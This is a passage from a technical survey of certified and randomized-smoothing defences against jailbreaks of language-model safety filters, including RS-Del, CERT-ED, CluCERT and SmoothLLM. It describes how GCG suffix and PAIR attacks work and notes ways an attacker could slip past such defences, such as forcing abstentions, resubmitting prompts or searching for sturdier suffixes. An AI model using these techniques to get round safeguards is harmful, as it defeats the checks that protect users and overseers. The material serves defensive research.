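In the ideal case the clean score is 1, and a majority vote certifies d edits as long as β^d is at least 0.5, where β is the masking rate. With a masking rate of 0.9, the vote certifies at most six edits, because 0.9^6 is 0.53 and 0.9^7 is 0.48. The table shows the lowest masking rate for several edit budgets and its effect on a 16-token request.

| Edits to certify | Tokens hidden | Tokens still visible, on average | Copies that are completely blank |
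|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 8.0 | 0.002% |
| 2 | 70.7% | 4.7 | 0.4% |
| 6 | 89.1% | 1.7 | 16% |
| 20 | 96.6% | 0.5 | 57% |

The masking rate in the last row is too high to use here. A blank copy looks the same whatever the 16 tokens were, so a filter can't flag it without also flagging harmless prompts. If the filter passes blank copies, p_A is at most 0.43 and the majority vote fails even when there is no attack. A masking rate of 0.9 is hardly better on a request this short, because 19% of the copies are blank and another 33% show a single token. A filter that needs two tokens to recognise anything could reach a clean score of at most 0.49.

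Chen and colleagues describe this obstacle with a quantity K, the smallest number of positions whose removal destroys the harmful meaning of a prompt. In their example, a request that depends on a harmful action and its target has K = 2. Masking hides all K positions with probability β^K, and a filter that judges by meaning should then answer "safe". So p_A is at most 1 − β^K. Putting that into the masking bound shows that a certificate for d edits requires

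β^d − β^K ≥ τ.

Therefore, d is always smaller than K, at any masking rate and for any positive threshold. For K = 2 and one edit, the left-hand side peaks at 0.25, when half the tokens are hidden, so a threshold above 0.25 certifies nothing for such a request. A majority vote needs a K of at least 5 to certify even one edit. Chen and colleagues annotated their 50 AdvBench requests by hand and found an average K of 3.12.

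A filter can exceed these limits by continuing to flag text that has lost its harmful content. That may be acceptable when the remaining fragment still looks suspicious, but it generally means refusing harmless prompts.

### Radii for harmful requests

This explains why Chen and colleagues set their threshold as low as one copy in about 22,000. With tokens replaced at random (β = 0.1), the GPT-4o detector had an average certified radius of 2.02 substitutions, close to the 2.12 that their annotations of K would allow. Under the same random replacement, the average radius for smaller models was 1.86 for Llama-2-7B, 1.54 for Llama-3-8B and 1.02 for Vicuna-7B.

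These results depend on the low threshold. In six representative configurations, raising it to 0.1 or 0.5 reduced the average radius to zero. This follows from the masking formula, because with β = 0.1 a single edit leaves a guaranteed score of at most 0.1, even if the clean score is perfect.

For suffixes, Chen and colleagues report a larger average radius, 6.41, with Llama-3-8B as the detector, but their set-up is different. They keep the first ten tokens of the request fixed, add 20 repetitions of a padding string to the end, then randomly replace tokens after the tenth, with β = 0.25. The radius counts substitutions among these later tokens. It doesn't certify the length of an arbitrary suffix, and it holds only if the attacker leaves the first ten tokens unchanged.

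Those ten tokens make up most of an average AdvBench request, so the detector nearly always has some evidence to use. With masking instead of replacement, the average radius in the same setting was 6.57. The formula allows at most 7, because 0.25^7 is just above the threshold and 0.25^8 is below it. Raising β to 0.5 increases the limit to 14 and the measured average to 12.35. These radii mostly reflect the choice of β and τ. If β is 1, the detector receives only the fixed opening, and the radius becomes infinite for any prompt whose opening it flags.

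Longer text can tolerate more damage. Chen and colleagues tested this by repeating each request up to five times and certifying edits anywhere in the text. For a single copy of the request, random replacement gave a smaller average radius at β = 0.25 than at β = 0.1 (1.06 against 1.54). With five repetitions, β = 0.25 gave the larger radius (6.62 against 3.94). They point out that this repetition is artificial, since a real document rarely states its harmful request five times. The annotated limit for five repetitions was 14.60, more than twice the certified radius, mostly because the noise hid important and unimportant words at the same rate.

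### Deleting tokens instead of hiding them

Masking preserves the length of a prompt. If the attacker inserts one token, every copy of x′ is one token longer than every copy of x, so the two sets never overlap and the bound gives no guarantee. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) removed this restriction by deleting tokens at random and closing the gaps.

A defence against insertions and substitutions only needs to delete words from copies of the prompt, because any two similar texts have a long subsequence in common. For example, x = "how to pick a lock" and x′ = "how to quickly pick that lock" differ by one insertion and one substitution. Deleting words from either prompt can produce "how to pick lock" or a shorter fragment such as "pick lock".

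Let p_del be the probability of deleting each token. A copy of x is certain to be such a fragment if deletion removes "a", which happens with probability p_del. A copy of x′ has to lose both "quickly" and "that". Each way of reaching a shared fragment from x therefore has a counterpart from x′ that is p_del times as likely, because x′ has one more token to remove. The bound for this pair is

g(x′) ≥ p_del × (p_A − (1 − p_del)).

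In general, the term in brackets reflects the tokens of x that the attacker replaced or removed, and the factor in front reflects the change in length. A substitution lowers the bound at least as much as an insertion or a deletion does. For any mixture of up to r edits, this gives

g(x′) ≥ p_A − (1 − p_del^r).

This is the masking bound with p_del in place of β, but it holds for every text within edit distance r. Unlike the masking bound, it isn't the strongest possible. The usual worst-case calculation was intractable for edit distance, so RS-Del drops some terms from the sum.

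If the attacker can only add tokens, the bound improves to p_A × p_del^r, the clean score multiplied by the chance that deletion removes everything the attacker added. Deletion smoothing is then a random version of erase-and-check in infusion mode. A majority vote still needs a deletion rate of about 0.966 to certify 20 added tokens. With a threshold as low as the one Chen and colleagues use, a rate of about 0.61 would be enough for a clean score near 1, and the filter would see about six tokens of a 16-token request. A threshold that low would also bring back the false-alarm problem of erase-and-check.

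The RS-Del experiments test malware detection with MalConv, a small neural network that reads a program as a sequence of bytes. On one of two datasets, the ordinary network classified 98.9% of files correctly. With 99.5% of the bytes deleted from every copy, accuracy was still 96.5% and the median certified radius was 137 bytes. For 91% of the files, the verdict was correct and certified against any 128 edits. Deleting 99.9% of the bytes raised the median radius to 688 bytes but lowered accuracy to 83.7%.

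The formula lets a majority vote certify at most 138 edits at a deletion rate of 99.5%, so the median file's certified radius is within one byte of the maximum. As in the suffix setting, the deletion rate sets the radius, and the classifier determines how many files reach it. Deleting this much works because programs are long. A file of 250,000 bytes keeps about 1,250, whereas a 16-token prompt would nearly always be deleted entirely. On the second dataset, which was harder, deleting 99% of the bytes reduced accuracy from 98.9% to 86.9%.

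*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to more than two classes and applied it to English text, counting edits in words. It used RoBERTa, a language model similar to DistilBERT, trained on texts with words deleted. Without this training, the model would have to classify copies unlike its training texts. The training can't weaken the proof, because the proof holds for any filter. The last column of the table gives the formula's limit for a perfect classifier.

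| Task | Average words | Deletion rate | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with smoothing | Median radius | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topic (AG-News) | 38 | 80% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 | 3 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 231 | 90% | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 | 6 |
| Spam (Spam-assassin) | 228 | 90% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 | 6 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 90% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 | 6 |
| Satirical news (SatNews) | 385 | 95% | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 | 13 |

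The results for spam and film reviews differ even though the texts are about equally long and lose the same share of words. Signs of spam run through a whole message, so 23 surviving words are usually enough to identify it, whereas the verdict of a review can depend on one adjective or a "not". A request for dangerous information is probably more like a review in this respect, and it is also much shorter.

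At the same rates, deletion was more accurate than masking on four of the five datasets and certified a similar number of edits. Its certificates also cover insertions and deletions, so its certified set on SatNews was up to 10^10 times as large as masking's for the same accuracy. Prediction and certification also ran about three times faster, because the model reads a shortened text without blanks.

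A fixed deletion rate suits only one length of text. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) raises the rate for longer texts so that about the same number of words survives in every copy. If that number is 20, a 200-word text loses 90% of its words and a 1,000-word text loses 98%. Fixed rates of 90% and 98% would give limits of six and 34 edits, respectively.

The proof becomes harder because an attacker who adds words also changes the deletion rate. AdaptDel therefore checks every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions within the budget, each with its own pair of rates, and solves a small knapsack problem for each. On four text datasets, the average certified radius rose by more than 50% over the fixed-rate methods, while accuracy on unattacked text fell by no more than two percentage points. The gains came mainly from long inputs, and results were mixed for the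 shorter half of the Yelp reviews. The simpler of the two versions tested applies a minimum deletion rate to short texts, so it would treat a one-sentence prompt much as the fixed-rate methods do.

### Certified semantic smoothing

*RS-Del* and its successors certify classifiers of files and documents. In February 2026, *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* proposed a version for chat models, called certified semantic smoothing, and reported average radii of 14 to 23 tokens. The paper's proof doesn't support these radii, which are much larger than the two substitutions that Chen and colleagues certify.

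The method divides the input into a fixed part, such as the system prompt and the chat template, and a user's part of N tokens. Each copy keeps the whole fixed part and a random selection of exactly k of the N tokens. The model can't attend to the other tokens, and the selected ones keep their original positions. The copies can share the computation for the fixed part. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to judge these incomplete prompts as "safe" or "harmful", then took a majority vote across the copies.

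If the attacker has replaced r tokens, the probability that a copy includes none of them is

ρ = C(N − r, k) / C(N, k).

This has the role that β^d has in random masking. The attacker can lower the winning verdict's share of the votes, p_A, by at most 1 − ρ and raise the other verdict's share, p_B, by the same amount. The vote is safe if

p_A − p_B > 2(1 − ρ).

The paper's proof derives this condition, but its theorem and algorithm both give it as p_A − p_B > 1 − 2ρ, which is weaker by 1 and doesn't follow.

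A counterexample shows that the printed condition is wrong. Suppose each copy keeps half the tokens, and the filter flags every copy that contains a particular word and 2% of the copies that don't. It flags 51% of the copies overall, so the verdict is "harmful" by a margin of 0.02. For one edit, ρ is 0.5 and the printed condition requires only a margin above zero, so it certifies the prompt. But an attacker can flip the verdict by replacing that word with one the filter ignores, which reduces the share of flagged copies to about 2%.

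The correct condition is much stricter. No margin can exceed 1, so ρ must be greater than 0.5. With 70% or 50% of the tokens kept, a single edit violates this, so the certified radius is zero. With 30% kept, at most one edit can be certified. The paper reports average radii of 14.3 to 15.2, 18.1 to 18.9, and 22.5 to 22.9 for these three settings.

The first two averages are too high even for the condition as printed. With the paper's 100,000 copies per prompt and 99.9% confidence, even a unanimous vote would meet that condition for at most seven edits when the copies keep 70% of the tokens, and at most 13 when they keep half. The paper describes the edit budget as including insertions and deletions, but the proof compares prompts position by position, so it covers only substitutions.

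The measured results don't depend on the certificate. With 70% of the tokens kept, GCG's success rate fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. These figures may also be unreliable, because the paper is inconsistent elsewhere. It measures usefulness by accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and reports 94.1% in one table and 67.9% in another for the same setting.

### Voting over separate parts

All the voting methods so far need randomness, because the copies overlap and one edited token can appear in many of them. A defender can avoid this by splitting the input into parts that share no tokens and running the model once on each part. Replacing a token then affects only the part that contains it.

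Suppose n₁ parts vote for the leading verdict and n₂ for the runner-up. Each spoiled part can take one vote from the leader and give it to the runner-up, so the result is certain to stand against d edits if

n₁ − n₂ > 2d.

If the parts vote nine to one, the certificate covers three corrupted parts, because changing three votes would still leave a majority of six to four. The method uses no sampling, so the certificate needs no confidence level. The method also takes little computation, because although m parts require m passes, together they contain the input only once, plus the instructions that accompany each part.

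RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies the idea to systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. The model answers from each passage separately, and the defence combines the answers so that a few corrupted passages can't control the result. Even a completely rewritten passage can spoil only one answer, so the defence assumes only that the attacker corrupts few passages. That is far more realistic than assuming the attacker can substitute only a handful of tokens. The defence suits cases where a third party plants text on a web page, provided that most of the retrieved passages are uncorrupted and can answer the question on their own.

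Saha and colleagues used a similar vote for malware, splitting each program into fixed-size chunks. This protects against an attacker who overwrites one short, continuous patch, which touches only one or two chunks. Huang and colleagues object that many published attacks on malware detectors aren't limited to such patches. Inserting even one byte near the start of a program shifts everything after it, which can change every later chunk. Passages avoid this problem because adding a sentence to one leaves the others unchanged.

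Splitting a user's request into parts is a problem for a filter because the parts may not look harmful on their own. The defender could use a low threshold here too and flag a prompt when at least t parts look harmful. If n parts of the original prompt look harmful, the certificate covers n − t edits. Even with t = 1, protection against two edits requires three parts that are each recognisably harmful without the others. If a 16-token request is cut into four, the first part might be "Explain how to do", which no sensible filter would flag.

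## Why a vote needs many samples

A vote over separate parts of an input takes one pass per part, but a vote over random copies takes far more. Published text certificates use between about 1,000 and a million copies of each prompt. One reason is a general limit on what a defender can prove by running a filter without looking inside it. The other is that a defender who estimates a score from a sample has to allow for the chance that the sample is unusually favourable.

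### The black-box argument

The argument for many passes has three premises:

1. The proof treats the filter as a black box. It uses the filter's verdicts on texts, but no knowledge of its weights or structure.
2. The guarantee covers every prompt within the edit budget.
3. One forward pass gives the filter's verdict on one text and leaves its verdicts on all other texts open.

Suppose a defender runs the filter on a million prompts within the budget and it flags them all. Another filter could flag the same million and still let through one prompt that the defender didn't try, so these results don't prove that either filter is safe. To certify an ordinary filter by testing, the defender would have to run it on every prompt within the budget. For two substitutions in a 16-token request, that means about two trillion runs.

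Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020) study this problem formally in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*. One query is enough to show that a classifier gets a given input wrong, but it may take many more to find out whether a small alteration to the input would change the answer. For some simple families of classifiers, no finite number of queries is enough. For others, querying a finite "witness set" of inputs settles the question, because the defender already knows which family the classifier belongs to. Knowing the family helps little with a large neural network, which can represent an enormous range of functions.

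All three premises still hold for smoothing, but it certifies a different decision, one based on the filter's average score over randomly altered copies of the prompt. Two similar prompts share many of these copies, which limits how far their average scores can differ, whatever the filter does. The defender therefore only has to estimate the clean prompt's average score, p_A. Huang and colleagues used RS-Del to certify malware verdicts against 128 edits with around 1,000 queries per file, where brute force would have needed more than 10^308.

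The clean score is still an average over many texts. Masking can turn a 16-token request into 2^16 = 65,536 different copies, and a 36-token prompt into 69 billion. For the short request, a defender could run the filter on every copy and calculate p_A exactly, with no confidence level. That would take fewer passes than the million samples Chen and colleagues draw per prompt, but it only works if the filter always gives the same verdict on the same text. With longer prompts or random replacement, the defender has to sample because there are far too many copies to list.

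Every way of reducing the computation except early stopping gives up one of this argument's premises or its guarantee. Methods that calculate bounds from the filter's weights no longer treat the filter as a black box. Defences that assume adversarial suffixes are fragile no longer cover every prompt within the budget. A filter that scores every beginning of a text in one left-to-right pass doesn't need a separate pass for each verdict. RandEC and the other empirical variants of erase-and-check keep the premises but lose the guarantee. Early stopping keeps both, and just avoids collecting more evidence than a prompt needs.

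### What a sample can prove

If a filter flags all N copies in a sample, p_A could still be below 1. The defender therefore uses a lower confidence bound, the smallest value of p_A at which so good a result would still have probability α. Here α is the risk the defender accepts that the bound is too high. A unanimous result has probability p_A^N, so the bound is

α^(1/N).

With α = 0.001 and ten copies, the lower bound is 0.501. Ten unanimous votes are therefore barely enough to show that a majority of all possible copies would be flagged, which leaves almost no margin for votes that an attack could change.

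Under the masking bound, a majority vote certifies d edits if p_A is at least 1.5 − β^d. A unanimous sample is therefore large enough when

N ≥ ln α / ln(1.5 − β^d).

The table gives the smallest such N for α = 0.001 and two masking rates.

| Edits to certify | p_A needed, β = 0.9 | Copies, β = 0.9 | p_A needed, β = 0.99 | Copies, β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 14 | 0.510 | 11 |
| 2 | 0.690 | 19 | 0.520 | 11 |
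| 4 | 0.844 | 41 | 0.539 | 12 |
| 6 | 0.969 | 217 | 0.559 | 12 |
| 7 | above 1 | impossible | 0.568 | 13 |
| 20 | above 1 | impossible | 0.682 | 19 |
| 50 | above 1 | impossible | 0.895 | 63 |
| 68 | above 1 | impossible | 0.995 | 1,411 |
| 69 | above 1 | impossible | above 1 | impossible |

The number of copies needed, N, rises slowly over the first few edits and steeply over the last ones. Near the limit, N is roughly ln(1/α) divided by β^d − 0.5, and β^d − 0.5 shrinks towards zero. Greater confidence requires far fewer extra copies. For six edits, reducing α from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the sample, from 217 copies to 433.

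The β = 0.99 columns apply only to long texts, since 85% of the copies of a 16-token request would be blank.

These counts are minimums, because they assume a unanimous vote. For six edits at β = 0.9, a single dissenting vote raises the number of copies needed from 217 to 290. If the true clean score is 0.98, the defender needs about 2,000 copies, and if it is below 0.969, no number of copies is enough.

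A threshold as low as Chen and colleagues' one copy in 22,000 requires even larger samples. At a masking rate of 0.1, four edits leave a guaranteed score of at most 0.0001, just above that threshold. To certify four edits, the defender has to show that p_A is above 0.99994, which takes about 85,000 unanimous copies at 99% confidence. Certifying three edits takes about 4,800 copies.

This helps explain why Chen and colleagues drew a million copies. When they recalculated their bounds as if they had drawn only 10,000 with the same success rates, the average radius across six configurations fell from 1.64 to 1.39 for masking and from 1.63 to 1.37 for random replacement.

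### Sample sizes in published work

| Work | Copies per input | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, CERT-ED | 1,000 for the verdict, 4,000 for the radius | 95% |
| Wang and colleagues, CluCERT | 1,000 | 95% |
| Certified semantic smoothing | 100,000 | 99.9% |
| Chen and colleagues | 1,000,000 | 99% |

Work on images uses similar numbers of samples. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that smoothing usually requires tens or hundreds of thousands of samples, and identifies this as an obstacle to applying it to models that generate text.

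Huang and colleagues draw one sample to choose the verdict and another to calculate the radius, because the verdict with the most votes in the first sample may have won partly by luck. If the defender used the same votes to calculate the bound, that luck would make the bound too high. RS-Del abstains if the second sample doesn't support the verdict strongly enough. A safety filter then needs a rule for abstentions, and if it lets those prompts through, an attacker only has to cause an abstention.

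The confidence level applies to each input separately. Chen and colleagues certify 50 prompts at 99% each, without correcting for the number of prompts. If every bound had the full 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all 50 were right would be 61%. Being 99% confident in all 50 bounds together would take almost twice as many unanimous copies per prompt.

### Certifying a prompt and serving a request

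A defender can issue certificates offline, on test prompts, to learn how much editing the defence withstands. When a user sends a prompt, the defence only has to return the verdict that the average over all possible copies would give. A reliable vote can do this with far fewer copies than a certificate requires.

Suppose the certificate guarantees that an attacked prompt still has a score of at least 0.6. The filter then flags each random copy with a probability of at least 0.6, and the defence errs if the filter flags fewer than half the copies in the sample. The table shows the worst case, a score of exactly 0.6.

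| Votes per request | Error on one submission | At least one error in 100 submissions |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 25% | practically certain |
| 101 | 2% | 88% |
| 1,001 | 8 × 10^-11 | 8 × 10^-9 |

The last column matters because an attacker can send the same prompt repeatedly, and each submission gets new random copies. A 2% error rate per submission gives the attacker an 88% chance of success over 100 submissions. Keeping that risk to 1% takes about 340 votes per request.

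The defender could instead generate the random choices from a secret key and the text of the prompt, so that the same prompt always gets the same copies. The attacker could get around this by changing one junk token, which produces a new set of copies.

A guaranteed score of 0.6 is fairly far above the 0.5 threshold. At a masking rate of 0.9, six edits leave a guaranteed score of at most 0.531, and a vote of 1,001 copies at that score errs about 2% of the time. The number of copies needed for a given error rate grows with the inverse square of the margin above 0.5, so a margin one-third as large needs about nine times as many copies. A defender who advertises the largest certifiable radius therefore needs more computation on every request, as well as offline.

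With a very low threshold, serving can take as much computation as certifying. With two edits and a masking rate of 0.1, the guaranteed score is at most 0.01, so the defence needs 299 copies for a 95% chance that at least one is flagged. With four edits, it needs about 30,000. In samples of fewer than about 22,000 copies, one flagged copy is enough to exceed the threshold that Chen and colleagues use, so the defence works much like erase-and-check and accumulates false alarms in the same way.

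Some services might want a certificate with each verdict. For example, a "safe" verdict with a certified radius of two would show that the received prompt is more than two edits away from any prompt the defence flags. Issuing these certificates would require the full certification sample for every request.

### Stopping early

Many prompts are clear cases, and a fixed sample size wastes passes on them. Stopping once the votes seem settled would save passes, but it is risky with an ordinary confidence bound, because each check of the votes is another chance to mistake a lucky run for proof.

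*Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) handles this by fixing the number of sampling stages in advance. The defender chooses a target radius and draws a small sample. If the sample is enough to certify that radius, the defender stops. If it suggests that more samples won't help, the defender gives up. Otherwise, the defender draws a new, much larger sample. With s stages, each stage uses α/s, which keeps the total risk at α.

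With three stages and α = 0.001, the correction increases the number of copies needed by only about 15%. At β = 0.9, one edit needs 16 unanimous copies instead of 14, and six edits need 251 instead of 217.

*Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2021) uses a small first sample to roughly estimate p_A, then chooses the smallest sample that keeps the loss of radius within a set limit. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls slow prediction and certification the main weakness of smoothing. It proposes confidence sequences, which are bounds that hold at every sample size at once, so the defender can stop at any point. These methods save passes on prompts that cannot reach the target and on prompts that reach it easily, but none of them lowers the minimum number of samples needed for a unanimous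 vote.

Early stopping helps more when serving requests. Suppose the defence draws copies one at a time and stops when one verdict leads by ten votes. If an attacked prompt has a score of 0.6, the chance that the wrong verdict gets there first is

1 / (1 + (0.6/0.4)^10) = 1.7%.

That is slightly better than a fixed vote of 101 copies, and it takes about 48 copies on average. An ordinary prompt on which 95% of the copies agree takes about 11. Requiring a lead of 23 brings the risk over 100 submissions below 1%, and the ordinary prompt then takes about 26 copies instead of the 340 in a fixed vote.

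An attacker can push the number of copies back up by sending prompts that split the vote evenly. Such a prompt takes 100 copies on average when the required lead is ten, and 529 when it is 23. A service would have to keep capacity for these prompts, or cap the number of copies and refuse any prompt still undecided at the cap.

The saving also depends on the threshold being near one half. With the very low threshold, checking can stop at the first flagged copy of a harmful prompt, but it has to cover every copy of a harmless one because a flag on any remaining copy would change the result.

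### Batches and shorter copies

The copies don't depend on one another, so a graphics processor can run many of them in one batch. When the batch is small, the processor spends much of its time loading the filter's weights from memory, so a few more copies add little delay. A vote of 101 copies may therefore take little longer than a single check.

The amount of computation stays the same, however, and a busy service could have used that capacity for other people's requests. Staged sampling also limits the benefit, since the defender has to wait for one batch to finish before deciding whether to run the next. A practical compromise is to draw copies in batches of perhaps 20 and check the lead after each batch.

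Shorter copies reduce the computation. If the defence deletes 90% of the tokens instead of masking them, 217 copies together contain as many tokens as about 22 full prompts. With 99% deleted, the 1,411 copies needed for 68 edits contain as many as 14 full prompts, so the larger certificate requires fewer tokens in total. This assumes the classifier reads only the shortened text. The reduction is much smaller for a language model that needs a page of instructions with every copy, unless it can reuse the computation for the instructions.

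### Cheaper copies in CluCERT

CluCERT, which Wang and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in March 2026, reduces the computation needed to make the copies. It builds on SelfDenoise, an earlier method that masks words at random and has a language model fill the gaps before classification. Filling the gaps makes the copies easier to classify, but the language model has to write a new text for every copy.

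The procedure has four steps:

1. A language model ranks the words of the input by importance and drops the least important ones.
2. The defence picks random positions and replaces the words there with synonyms from a dictionary or with words that have similar embeddings.
3. It groups the copies by meaning and keeps only the largest group.
4. A language model classifies the copies in that group, and the majority verdict wins.

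Wang and colleagues estimate that this is about 6.8 times as fast as SelfDenoise for 1,000 copies of one input. They attribute the gain mainly to replacing the language model's rewriting with a synonym lookup. Discarding copies before classification can also save some passes, but the defence still starts from 1,000 copies and classifies every copy in the largest group. It prepares a large sample faster, but the vote still needs a large sample for statistical reasons.

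CluCERT's reported radii are also slightly larger. With GPT-3.5 as the classifier, its average radius for short film reviews was 1.58 words, compared with 1.38 for SelfDenoise and 1.24 for plain masking. For news topics, the three averages were 3.51, 3.08 and 2.78. Grouping the copies accounted for only part of the increase, since CluCERT without grouping reached 1.51 and 3.38.

There are several reasons to doubt that these radii are valid guarantees. The most serious is that the proof limits how far an edit can move the average over all random copies, but the algorithm discards every copy outside the largest group before calculating its confidence bound. Suppose 51% of the copies form a group that all vote "harmful", and the other 49% form a group that all vote "safe". After filtering, the vote for "harmful" is unanimous and the bound is close to 1. An edit that moves 2% of the copies into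 the other group makes that group the largest, and the vote becomes unanimously "safe".

Wang and colleagues state a theorem that grouping increases the certified radius. The theorem assumes that grouping raises the leading verdict's share and lowers every other share, which a defender would need to establish for each input. Even under that assumption, the conclusion is too strong, because the radius is a whole number and a small rise in the leading share may not be enough to increase it.

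CluCERT replaces a hidden word with a synonym, whereas ordinary masking removes every trace of it. If the attacker's word has different synonyms from the original, the copies can differ even when the random choice covers the edit. The overlap then depends on how similar the two lists of synonyms are. The theorem includes a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for the stability of this replacement step, and a smaller γ gives a larger radius. For an arbitrary classifier, ordinary masking only justifies γ = 1.

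Wang and colleagues state that the radius applies to the shortened text. An attacker edits the original prompt, though, and changing one word there could alter the ranking and so change several words in the shortened text. A radius of two for the shortened text therefore doesn't guarantee protection against two edits to the original prompt.

A defender could filter copies and keep the certificate by fixing in advance a rule that judges each copy on its own, and counting every rejected copy as a vote against the verdict. The rule would then count as part of the classifier in the proof. But this filtering could only lower the winning verdict's share, so it would never increase the certified radius.

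## Certificates that assume attacks are fragile

Smoothing a filter gives a bound that holds for every edit within the budget, but it takes thousands of copies of the prompt and covers only the filter's decision. SmoothLLM uses about ten copies and votes over the protected model's own answers, but to do this its proof has to assume that adversarial suffixes are fragile.

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SMOOTHLLM*, based this assumption on an experiment. They used GCG to find suffixes that made Llama 2 and Vicuna answer requests they would normally refuse, then changed random characters in each suffix. Such changes tend to make the suffix fail because GCG tunes an exact string. Changing 5% of the characters was usually enough to halve the attack's success rate, and changing 10% cut it to below 1% for some kinds of change.

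### How SmoothLLM decides

The defence has four steps:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly change q% of the characters in each. The defender can swap characters for random ones, insert new ones, or overwrite one continuous patch.
2. Have the protected model write an answer to every copy.
3. Have a judge label each answer "jailbroken" or "not jailbroken".
4. If more than half the answers are jailbroken, return one of those at random. Otherwise, return one of the others.

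The changes fall anywhere in the prompt, because the defender doesn't know where the suffix is or whether there is one.

Step 4 can return an answer that the judge has labelled jailbroken, because the judge can be very crude. For GCG attacks, Robey and colleagues counted an answer as jailbroken unless it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". That test also labels harmless answers, such as a soup recipe, as jailbroken, so the defence can't block every answer with that label. In effect, it treats the labels on the copies' answers as votes on whether to comply.

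A judge that could recognise harmful content would make the vote less useful, since the defender could run it on a single answer and block that answer if it was harmful. For other attacks the researchers used stronger judges, either GPT-4 or a safety classifier called Llama Guard. A defence that uses such a judge has to run it on all N answers.

### Deriving the success probability

Robey and colleagues call a suffix k-unstable if the attack fails exactly when at least k of the suffix's characters have changed. Suppose the prompt has m characters, of which m_S belong to the suffix, and the defence swaps M of them, where M is q% of m rounded down. The number of swaps that land in the suffix, X, follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing without replacement:

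P(X = i) = C(m_S, i) × C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M).

The first factor counts the ways to choose i positions inside the suffix, the second counts the ways to choose the remaining M − i positions outside it, and the denominator counts all choices of M positions.

A random replacement can happen to equal the original character, with probability 1/v for an alphabet of v characters. Let T(i) be the probability that at least k of the i swaps are real changes:

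T(i) = Σ C(i, j) (1 − 1/v)^j (1/v)^(i − j), summed from j = k to i.

The probability that a single copy defeats the attack is then

α = Σ P(X = i) T(i), summed from i = k to the smaller of M and m_S.

The copies are independent, and a tie counts in the defender's favour, so the vote succeeds if at least half the copies defeat the attack:

defence success probability = Σ C(N, t) α^t (1 − α)^(N − t), summed from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N.

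The original paper prints C(M, i) where C(m_S, i) belongs. With the printed formula, the probabilities of all possible values of X add up to about 0.00002 instead of 1 when q is 10% and the prompt is the average Llama 2 prompt in the experiments, with 168 characters and a 96-character suffix. Robey and colleagues report high success probabilities for prompts of this length, so the error is probably only in the printed formula.

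The table applies the corrected formula to the same average prompt, with an alphabet of 100 characters and ten copies.

| k | α at q = 5% | Vote succeeds | α at q = 10% | Vote succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.987 | over 99.99% | over 0.999 | over 99.99% |
| 5 | 0.514 | 66% | 0.992 | over 99.99% |
| 8 | 0.009 | 0.000002% | 0.795 | 99.3% |

Voting over ten copies brings the success rate close to 100% when α is well above one half, and close to zero when α is well below it. At q = 5%, the defence changes only eight characters, so a suffix with k = 8 survives unless all eight changes land in the suffix and actually alter it, and a suffix with k = 9 would always survive.

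The formula therefore calculates the defender's chance of success against a suffix already assumed to be fragile. It doesn't cover every prompt within an edit budget. The defender can't determine k from an incoming prompt, and the proof doesn't rule out an attacker searching for suffixes with a larger k. Robey and colleagues suggest adding randomness to the suffix search as a direction for stronger attacks.

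The definition covers changes only to the suffix, but SmoothLLM damages the request as well. The proof assumes that this damage doesn't affect whether the model refuses. That assumption may not hold, since a model trained to refuse clearly worded requests might not recognise a garbled one.

### Robustness and lost accuracy

The version that takes the least compute uses two copies. With q = 10%, it reduced GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 98% to 14% with swaps, 19% with insertions and 40% with patches. On Llama 2, the rate fell from 52% to about 3% with swaps or insertions and to 11% with patches. With swaps and more than six copies, the success rate was below 1% for both models.

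Robey and colleagues also tested ten copies at q = 5% on a standard set of harmful requests. GCG's success rate fell from 58% to 1% on Vicuna and from 34% to 1% on GPT-3.5. The defence was much weaker against PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewording a request until another complies. PAIR's success rate fell from 82% to 47% on Vicuna, from 76% to 12% on GPT-3.5 and from 50% to 25% on GPT-4. A perplexity filter did about as well as SmoothLLM against GCG (average success rates across four models were 0.5% with the filter and 0.75% with SmoothLLM), but it let through more PAIR attacks (36% compared with 21%).

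The defence damages harmless prompts as well as adversarial ones. PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning with two-choice questions, so guessing scores 50%. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at q = 5%.

| Copies | Llama 2, swaps | Llama 2, patches | Vicuna, swaps | Vicuna, patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76.7 | 76.7 | 77.4 | 77.4 |
| 2 | 55.1 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 60.2 |
| 10 | 62.1 | 67.0 | 66.1 | 68.7 |
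| 20 | 64.3 | 70.3 | 66.1 | 71.9 |

In the text of their paper, Robey and colleagues quote the results for 20 copies and patches, where accuracy falls by about six percentage points. They present two copies as an example of how much robustness one extra query can add, but with two copies Llama 2's accuracy is not far above guessing at q = 5%. The two-copy attack results come from q = 10%, where accuracy would presumably be lower still.

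Very heavy damage can also distort the measurements. At q = 20%, the models often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words. The judge counted these harmless replies as jailbreaks because they contained none of the refusal phrases.

Much of the lost accuracy seems recoverable. In one variant, if the model complies with all N damaged copies, it then answers the undamaged prompt, for a total of N + 1 answers. Otherwise the defence refuses. Robey and colleagues found that this variant matched the undefended model on an instruction-following test and resisted attacks about as well as the original defence. The paper prints the rule the other way round, so that the model answers the undamaged prompt when it refuses the copies. That would give the attacker the jailbroken answer, so the reported results make sense only if the printed rule is reversed.

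### Whether the attacker pays more

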